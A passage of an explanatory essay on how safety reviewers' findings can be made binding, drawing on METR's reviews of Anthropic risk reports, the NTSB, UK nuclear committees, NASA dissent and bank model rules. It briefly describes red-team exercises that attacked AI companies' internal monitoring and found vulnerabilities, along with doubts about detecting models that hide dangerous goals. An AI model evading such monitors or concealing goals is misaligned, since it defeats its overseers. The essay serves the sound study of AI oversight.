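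The veto still applied to the first review of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged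 material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, had argued a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that such an arrangement could not work. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw.

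### What deeper access found

The first test of METR's independence under looser terms was its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The earlier reviews had instead criticized the reasoning behind Anthropic's assurances.

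*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR studied the question for months with extensive internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate, which was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate came later and concerned how fast models were improving, not how fast research was going, so it doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's statement. It does suggest that Anthropic was close enough to doubling its research speed for the choice of evidence to matter.

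Anthropic gave METR measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with relevant staff, so METR no longer had to depend on a staff questionnaire. In May, METR had recommended looking at this broader kind of evidence, including research spending and the efficiency of algorithms. We can't tell from this whether Anthropic's own staff now get a better questionnaire.

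The evaluators' deeper access included evidence that the public could not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

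Outsiders could check the March review quite closely, because METR quoted the sentences it disputed and redactions had little effect on its conclusions. They have to trust METR much more on the November review. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

The November review arrived almost four months after the date it assessed. If the models had crossed the threshold by July, Anthropic would have benefited from a warning then. A correct answer in November helps with later models, but it leaves less time to respond than an early warning is supposed to provide.

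### Reviewing a method, a system or several companies

An outside review can also examine how a company tests its models before anyone argues over the results. METR did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, and in October 2025 it published a summary of its recommendations for the risk experiments and OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing the advice with the response serves much the same purpose as publishing two versions of a review. Reviewing the method is especially useful for downloadable models, because a company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

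Challengers can also attack the safeguards themselves. In March 2026, METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitoring and other review processes by trying to defeat them. Two weeks later it published the results of such an exercise, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is harder to resolve by adding a sentence to the report than a gap in an argument is, because someone can try the attack again.

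METR's evaluators wrote the safety argument themselves for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the danger of AI agents operating inside a company without its control. METR gave each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could then approve which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

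METR stated that it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automatically generated summary, companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point. If that is right, readers know which four companies stayed but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private report.

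### Was the conclusion ever at risk?

These reviews arguably improved the arguments in Anthropic's reports. METR's questions led to the correction of a false answer about training, exposed an inaccurate survey result and made some vague claims clearer. Readers also learned which parts METR still considered weak.

The other reading is that Anthropic's main conclusion was never likely to be overturned. In all three reviews up to May, and again in November, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. The models in the first three reviews were already in public use, and METR had no power to withdraw them. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report in effect concedes several objections he had raised without changing its conclusions. On this reading, Anthropic gains credibility from an outside review while risking only some embarrassment over details.

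Both readings fit the facts, and METR's detection rate probably differed between claims. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate AI research, METR's own tests of long software tasks would have had a good chance of revealing it, though the staff survey might have missed it. METR doubted that the available tests would show whether the model was hiding dangerous goals. METR's agreement about research ability should therefore raise an approver's confidence more than its agreement about sabotage.

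METR also told readers in its summary that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate, which ritual reviews rarely do. Reading that summary may make someone more confident that Opus 4.6 was safe but less confident that Anthropic had shown it. People who hear only that an independent evaluator agreed won't learn that METR found the evidence inadequate.

An outside review offers no protection in areas it doesn't examine. METR did not assess the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 risk report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an automatic filter meant to help prevent misuse of its AI for such weapons had had a gap for 11 months without the company noticing, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

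## What makes a challenge finding binding?

A finding is binding if it blocks or limits approval until the author answers it with a substantive change or a named person openly overrules it. Few organizations give reviewers that much power, but many give them part of it, such as the right to decide when to close a comment or to make a manager explain a refusal. METR had no power to delay any of the Anthropic models it reviewed, and the site manager could have approved the warehouse robot whatever the five engineers wrote.

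### The challenger decides when to close a finding

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It cannot order any of them to act, but it controls the status of its recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, every recommendation starts as open, and the Board decides when to close it and under which label. The robot's wet-floor comment could have ended up under several of these labels.

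| Status | When the Board uses it | A robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, and the Board thinks the evidence justifies asking again | The author sends a tyre data sheet |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the Board recommended | The author gives a date for wet-floor tests |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has finished the work | The robot stops safely in 59 wet runs |
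| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the aim in another way | A barrier keeps the robot out of wet areas |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuades the Board that the recommendation was mistaken | The author shows that the floor never gets wet |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the Board sees no point in arguing further | The company opens the loading bay without tests |

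Under this scheme, a promise to consider wet floors in issue 2 would leave the comment open. The company could still refuse to act, but the outcome would be logged as unacceptable, and a site manager who read "1 of 3 closed, unacceptable action" would at least ask what had happened.

The NTSB's record looks good for a body that can only recommend. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives a rate of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, with little change in between. Figures this steady are probably running totals, in which a bad year would not show. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and nine as unacceptable, or 88 percent acceptable, excluding other kinds of closure.

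Journalists who looked only at aviation found worse results. Since 2000, the NTSB has sent 1,396 of its 1,752 aviation recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that the Board closed nearly 25 percent of these as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash. That figure overstates outright refusals, since the Board may replace a recommendation because it has a better one. But a recommendation that is still open when the next aircraft crashes has not served its purpose, whoever was at fault.

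An acceptance rate also depends on what the challenger asks for. A board could reach 95 percent by recommending only what recipients already planned to do, so it is more informative to look at what changed. In September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. A missing lock ring had let part of the tail's trim mechanism unscrew in flight. In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations to the manufacturer. Two of the responses changed maintenance work. Mechanics must now fit a new lock ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, and they have clearer instructions for putting it back together. The third response was a message warning operators about unapproved seals, which is weaker because it doesn't ensure that the seals are removed.

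The three closures came more than three and a half years after the crash, and the NTSB says recommendations usually take several years to close. That pace may be tolerable for an aircraft type that is already flying, but it would be too slow to help with a robot due to start work within days.

### Whoever rejects advice must explain it to someone else

British nuclear operators must have a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the sites, sets the rules for these committees in licence condition 13. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains how its inspectors should check them. A committee has at least seven members, and five must attend each meeting, including at least one who is independent of the operator. The operator sends ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part,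 it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

The committee cannot block a proposal. ONR does not want operators to ask the committee to approve or endorse one, because that could undermine its role as an adviser. The committee can say that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that the operator reject it. A manager who wants to go ahead anyway must then explain why in writing to a regulator that can refuse permission for the work, which is much harder than answering a challenge with "noted" in a comment log.

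ONR also does not count employees, directors, contractors or consultants as independent, nor anyone else who benefits from the operator beyond the committee fee. This would exclude a consultant who hopes for another contract, like the ones who learned to go easy on their clients. Retired staff may fill an independent seat, but not as the only independent member. ONR can remove a member it does not accept.

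The weak point is the definition of advice. The duty to notify ONR covers only advice that, if ignored, could seriously harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. The operator can reject any other point without notifying ONR. Some threshold is necessary, or ONR would be notified of every trivial disagreement. But a chair who records a serious objection as a "point for consideration" removes the duty to explain. The operator also has to send ONR the minutes, so an inspector could notice this if the minutes describe the objection properly.

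There seems to be no public count of rejected advice, which makes the rule hard to judge. A low count could mean either that operators follow good advice or that committees avoid giving advice operators will reject. ONR warns its inspectors that compliance with the condition does not necessarily show that a committee is effective.

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a more public version of the same power. Congress created it in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites. The Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, normally within 45 days, and the government publishes both the recommendation and the reply. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. Secretaries have accepted the great majority of the Board's recommendations. But they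 accept a recommendation before the work is done, and the work has often taken years, so acceptance corresponds to the NTSB's "open, acceptable response" rather than to a closure.

### A duty to reply that nobody enforces

Coroners in England and Wales investigate unexplained deaths. A coroner who believes that similar deaths could follow must send a report to whoever could prevent them, often a hospital, a prison or a government department. The recipient is legally required to reply within 56 days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing. The report is usually made public, but there is no penalty for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to follow up on what the recipient promises.

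Researchers at King's College London examined coroners' reports on the deaths of pregnant women and new mothers between 2013 and 2023, and found no published response to roughly two-thirds of them. The sample was only a few dozen reports, and some replies may not have been published. A hospital trust that ignores a coroner will probably never hear about it again, whereas a nuclear operator that ignores its safety committee has to deal with an inspector who has read the minutes and can withhold consent for the next job. The Chief Coroner has since begun to publish the names of organizations that don't respond, which adds some embarrassment but no other penalty.

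Counting replies is also a poor measure, because "We have reminded staff of the policy" and a tyre data sheet would each count as one reply.

### Approval waits

ONR can divide the construction, commissioning or modification of a nuclear plant into stages separated by hold points, which the operator may not pass without ONR's consent. Operators also have their own independent assessors, who review important safety cases before the work begins. ONR keeps this review separate from the safety committee's work so that the committee can take a broader view of the site.

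The Hunterston B power station in Scotland shows how binding a hold can be. In March 2018, EDF shut down one of the station's two reactors for inspection and found that cracks were forming in the graphite core faster than it had predicted. The graphite bricks must keep their shape so that control rods can drop between them in an emergency. EDF needed ONR's permission to restart the reactor, and it spent more than two years on further inspections, modelling and experiments to argue that the core could safely tolerate more cracks than the existing limit allowed. In August 2020, ONR gave permission for about six months of operation.

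The finding led to substantive changes, even though EDF resolved it partly by moving the limit. EDF had to produce new evidence to do so, ONR's specialists examined that evidence, and the permission expired after a fixed amount of operation. By contrast, an author who rewrote "the robot stops" as "the robot stops under normal floor conditions" would have moved a limit without any evidence.

A hold works well where someone can say exactly what must not happen yet, as with a reactor, which is either running or shut down. A hold is harder to apply to a system that changes a little every week, because nobody can easily say which change needs permission.

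### Dissent reaches the approver unedited

None of these rules would have helped on the night before the *Challenger* launch if managers had still not passed the engineers' doubts on to their own superiors. After losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, NASA strengthened its procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision and thinks the issue is important enough can raise a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager then write down the facts they agree on, their opposing positions and their recommendations, and send this to the next level of management. The dissent can go as far as NASA's Administrator.

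Before the shuttle *Discovery* flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, said that it should not fly until engineers had dealt with foam that could break off its fuel tank. Foam had destroyed *Columbia*. They recorded their objections on the document that certified the shuttle as ready. Administrator Michael Griffin read them, disagreed, and publicly took responsibility for launching. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station.

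*Discovery*'s safe return does not prove Griffin right, since the shuttles had also returned safely from many flights with damaged O-rings. The procedure still worked as it should, because Griffin knew the strongest objection and who held it, and everyone knew who had overruled it. But Scolese and O'Connor were two of the most senior people in the agency, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a junior engineer.

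The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets any employee file a differing professional opinion. A small panel, including a member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013, arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. The reactors ran throughout, because filing a differing opinion guarantees a review and a written answer but does not stop the disputed activity in the meantime.

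Some NRC staff who used these routes said in the agency's own surveys that they suffered for it, for example through worse performance appraisals. Surveys can't establish that the dissent was the reason, and people whose opinions the agency has rejected may be inclined to see reprisals. But a belief in reprisals is enough to keep others quiet. Suppose all five engineers doubt the robot, and each has a 10 percent chance of filing a formal dissent. The site manager then has a 41 percent chance of receiving at least one. If stories about bad appraisals cut each engineer's chance to 2 percent, the site manager's chance falls to about 10 percent. Having dissenters' appraisals written by someone outside their line of management for the next year or two would probably help more than promising not to punish them.

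### The challenger can limit use

Banks use mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate how much they could lose. For fifteen years, American regulators' main advice on checking these models was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. This required incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who reported to the model's developer lacked the incentive to criticise it, and one whom nobody had to listen to couldn't get it changed.

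OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners, quotes the part of the guidance that gave challengers the most power. Staff who control risk should have "the authority to restrict the use of models" and should monitor any limits. They could let a bank use a model temporarily before checking it, but only with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the check. In small banks, where one person might oversee both the developers and the checkers, the handbook suggested sending disagreements to a management committee for a vote. That person would normally not vote if they sat on the committee.

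Restricting a model is often more sensible than banning it, because a model might be good enough for home loans in a stable market but useless in a crash. Similarly, the robot might be safe in dry aisles but dangerous in the loading bay.

But reviewers who have the authority do not always use it. In January 2012, while the 2011 guidance was in force, JPMorgan Chase began using a new model to measure the risk of a very large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank's own investigation later found that its model reviewers had noticed that the calculation relied on manual spreadsheets and was prone to error. They approved it anyway, on condition that the trading unit automate the process, and nobody checked whether it had. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look much less risky than it was. The bank lost about $6 billion on the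 portfolio that year. Other mistakes contributed more to the loss than the spreadsheet did, but the reviewers had found the weakness in time and set no date after which the bank would have to stop using the model if the process was still manual.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws both that guidance and the examiners' handbook. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term "effective challenge" and still says challengers should have the expertise, independence and standing to bring about change. It drops the sentence about authority to restrict models, though it mentions limits on use as one option when a bank urgently needs a model it has not finished validating.

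The new text is also explicitly unenforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. It is meant mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents because they consider them new and fast-changing, and they plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI.

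Orrick, a law firm, also notes that the regulators now put less weight on independence. In the regulators' view, the quality of a check depends on its rigour, not on where the checkers sit in the organization. The Nimrod case gives this view some support, since QinetiQ was independent of the aircraft's manufacturer and signed off reports it had not read. But rigour is no use if the challengers lack standing, as the engineers at Thiokol found. Independence is also easier to verify, because a bank examiner can check who reports to whom far more easily than whether someone thought hard. The regulators changed the guidance partly because supervisors had applied the old version more rigidly than its writers intended, particularly to small banks. A bank can still give its challengers the power to restrict a model, but it now has less reason to fear an examiner if it doesn't.

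### What binds AI companies in December 2026

An outside reviewer's finding does not by itself stop or limit the release of an AI model under any of the three sets of commitments that cover the leading developers.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with regular public risk reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances. Those experts can say publicly that the reasoning is poor, and METR now has a team inside the company whose reports Anthropic can't veto. But Anthropic's leadership decides whether to release a model and can rewrite the policy. A finding under this policy therefore has roughly the force of an NTSB recommendation, but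 the NTSB also has decades of published records of how its recommendations were closed, and this policy does not.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and not to proceed with a model that fails them. They also agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The company still judges whether the risk is acceptable, so an evaluator who finds a serious problem is advising the company, much as a nuclear safety committee advises an operator.

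The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, so an outside finding could limit a release in Europe if the Commission takes it up. These powers are only a few months old, and there is hardly any record to judge them by. They are also better suited to a model already on the market than to one due for release next week.

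Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the auditor and the internal team and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

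The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by then how they plan to put technical controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out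 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates would allow the committee to review compliance before the auditor has had anything to audit. The company could hire the auditor on the last day of December, 31 days before the committee meets, and adopt the audit standards on the day of the meeting. A first meeting may reasonably deal with plans, but if the company then announces that its board has reviewed compliance and its auditor is in place, readers may well be reassured by an audit that hasn't happened.

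Under the accord, an auditor's finding can limit a release only if the board committee decides it should. This power is real because a board can overrule a chief executive. But the committee's members owe duties to the company that wants to release the model, and no regulator backs them as ONR backs a nuclear safety committee. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and the accord allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Even without a law, a small addition would make the audits much stronger. A company that releases a model while a serious audit finding is open could publish the finding, its reasons for going ahead and the name of the person who decided.

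### Delay and trivial vetoes

Binding findings delay systems, and much of that delay is unnecessary. In the earlier example of 1,000 safety claims, the good review would block 170 claims, 80 of them false and 90 true. If every block lasts two weeks, more than half of the delay falls on systems that were already safe.

Dividing the 170 delays among the 80 false claims gives about two delays for each false claim caught, so the power to block is worth having if letting one false claim through would do more harm than about two delays of two weeks. A broken leg in a warehouse probably would. If the poor review from that example had the same power, it would block 100 claims to catch ten false ones, and a false claim would have to do more harm than ten such delays. The power to block increases both the benefit of good reviews and the harm from bad ones, so an organization should find out how good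 its reviewers are before letting them block claims.

Hunterston is an extreme example of delay, since a whole reactor produced no electricity for more than two years. But delay is often avoidable. A reviewer who joins at the start of a project can raise the problem of wet floors while the engineers are still choosing tyres. It also helps if a finding holds up only the use it concerns, so that a problem with a wet loading bay doesn't keep the robot out of a dry aisle.

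Reviewers who can block approval may also do so for trivial reasons. An engineer with a grudge, or just high standards, could hold up the robot over the definition of "touching". ONR addresses this with a threshold for what counts as advice, and NASA reserves formal dissent for disagreements important enough to need a decision from higher management. A company can set a more concrete requirement: to block approval, a reviewer must describe how someone could get hurt and what evidence or change would settle the matter. This would allow a finding such as "The robot could slide into a person on wet concrete; 59 wet runs without a slide would settle it", but exclude most spelling mistakes.

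### Softened findings and hidden approvers

Challengers may soften their findings once those findings are binding. An engineer who would write "major" on an advisory comment may hesitate if the word will lose the company a contract. This is a serious objection because the approver can't see the softening.

Whether making findings binding gets more false claims fixed depends on how many findings the reviewer holds back as a result. Suppose a reviewer notices 80 percent of false claims. If the findings are only advice, the reviewer reports all of them and the manager acts on half, so the company fixes 40 percent of the false claims. If the findings bind, the manager has to act on every one reported, but the reviewer reports only some. The company then fixes more false claims than it would with advice alone, as long as the reviewer still reports more than half of the findings. If the reviewer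 held back 40 percent of them, the company would fix 48 percent of the false claims. If the reviewer held back 60 percent, it would fix only 32 percent, and making the findings binding would have made the warehouse more dangerous.

Nobody seems to have measured how much real reviewers soften their findings. They would probably do it less if they could recommend a limited restriction instead of a complete halt, because "not in the loading bay until tested" is much easier to write than "do not open". They could also record what they saw before anyone discusses severity, so that a later reader can compare "slid 40 centimetres on a wet patch" with the rating "minor".

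Giving reviewers the power to block may also lead approvers to stop thinking. A site manager who knows that the reviewers can block the robot may treat the absence of a block as permission, and after an accident say that the reviewers passed it. This is a good reason for ONR to insist, as it does, that safety committees advise and do not approve. The operator then remains responsible and can't use a committee's signature as an excuse.

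The same principle works with binding findings if the approver has to do more than sign a form. The site manager could write a few sentences on why the robot is safe enough, which doubts remain, and how thoroughly the reviewers looked for problems. "No open findings" would not be an acceptable reason for approval.

### A procedure for the robot

The warehouse company could combine these rules in a procedure short enough for people to follow. Nobody has tested this combination, and the time limits are guesses that suit a small project.

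1. **Set the terms.** Before the review, the author signs a statement of what would sink the claim, such as one slide in 59 runs on wet concrete. The site manager picks at least two challengers, one of whom already has doubts about the robot and one of whom gets no other work from the company. They get the test logs and two days with the robot in the warehouse.
2. **Write findings that can be answered.** Each finding names the claim, explains how somebody could get hurt, and says what evidence or change would settle it. The challenger sets the severity. If anyone changes it later, the log keeps both ratings and the reason.
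3. **Hold the affected use.** A serious finding blocks the use it concerns and nothing else.
4. **Let the challenger close it.** The author has ten working days to respond. A plan leaves the finding open. The challenger closes it after seeing the change or the new evidence, and has five working days to do so or say what is missing. If the challenger misses that deadline, the manager decides.
5. **Send disagreements up unedited.** If author and challenger can't agree, each writes one page, and the manager reads both. The author's own boss has no vote.
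6. **Overrule in the open.** The manager may go ahead despite a serious finding, but has to sign the reasons and set a date on which the permission ends. The challengers, the company's directors and the workers' safety representative all receive a copy.
7. **Check the checkers.** Once a year, someone plants flaws in a copy of a safety case and counts how many the challengers find. The same person lists the findings that managers overruled and looks up what happened next.

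In the wet-floor case, an engineer spends Monday in the warehouse, sees rain blowing into the loading bay, and writes a serious finding. The robot starts work in the dry aisles on Wednesday as planned. The author sends a tyre data sheet, but the engineer leaves the finding open. Wet tests begin the following week, and the robot slides on the 23rd run. The company lowers the speed limit in the loading bay from 1.5 to 1 metre per second and restarts the 59 runs. This time the robot stops in all of them, and the engineer closes the finding. The safety case now contains a speed limit and a wet-floor test report.

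If a big delivery had been due before the tests were finished, the manager could have opened the loading bay anyway. That permission might have lasted five days, with a person walking ahead of the robot. The safety representative would have received the manager's signed reasons before the first lorry arrived.
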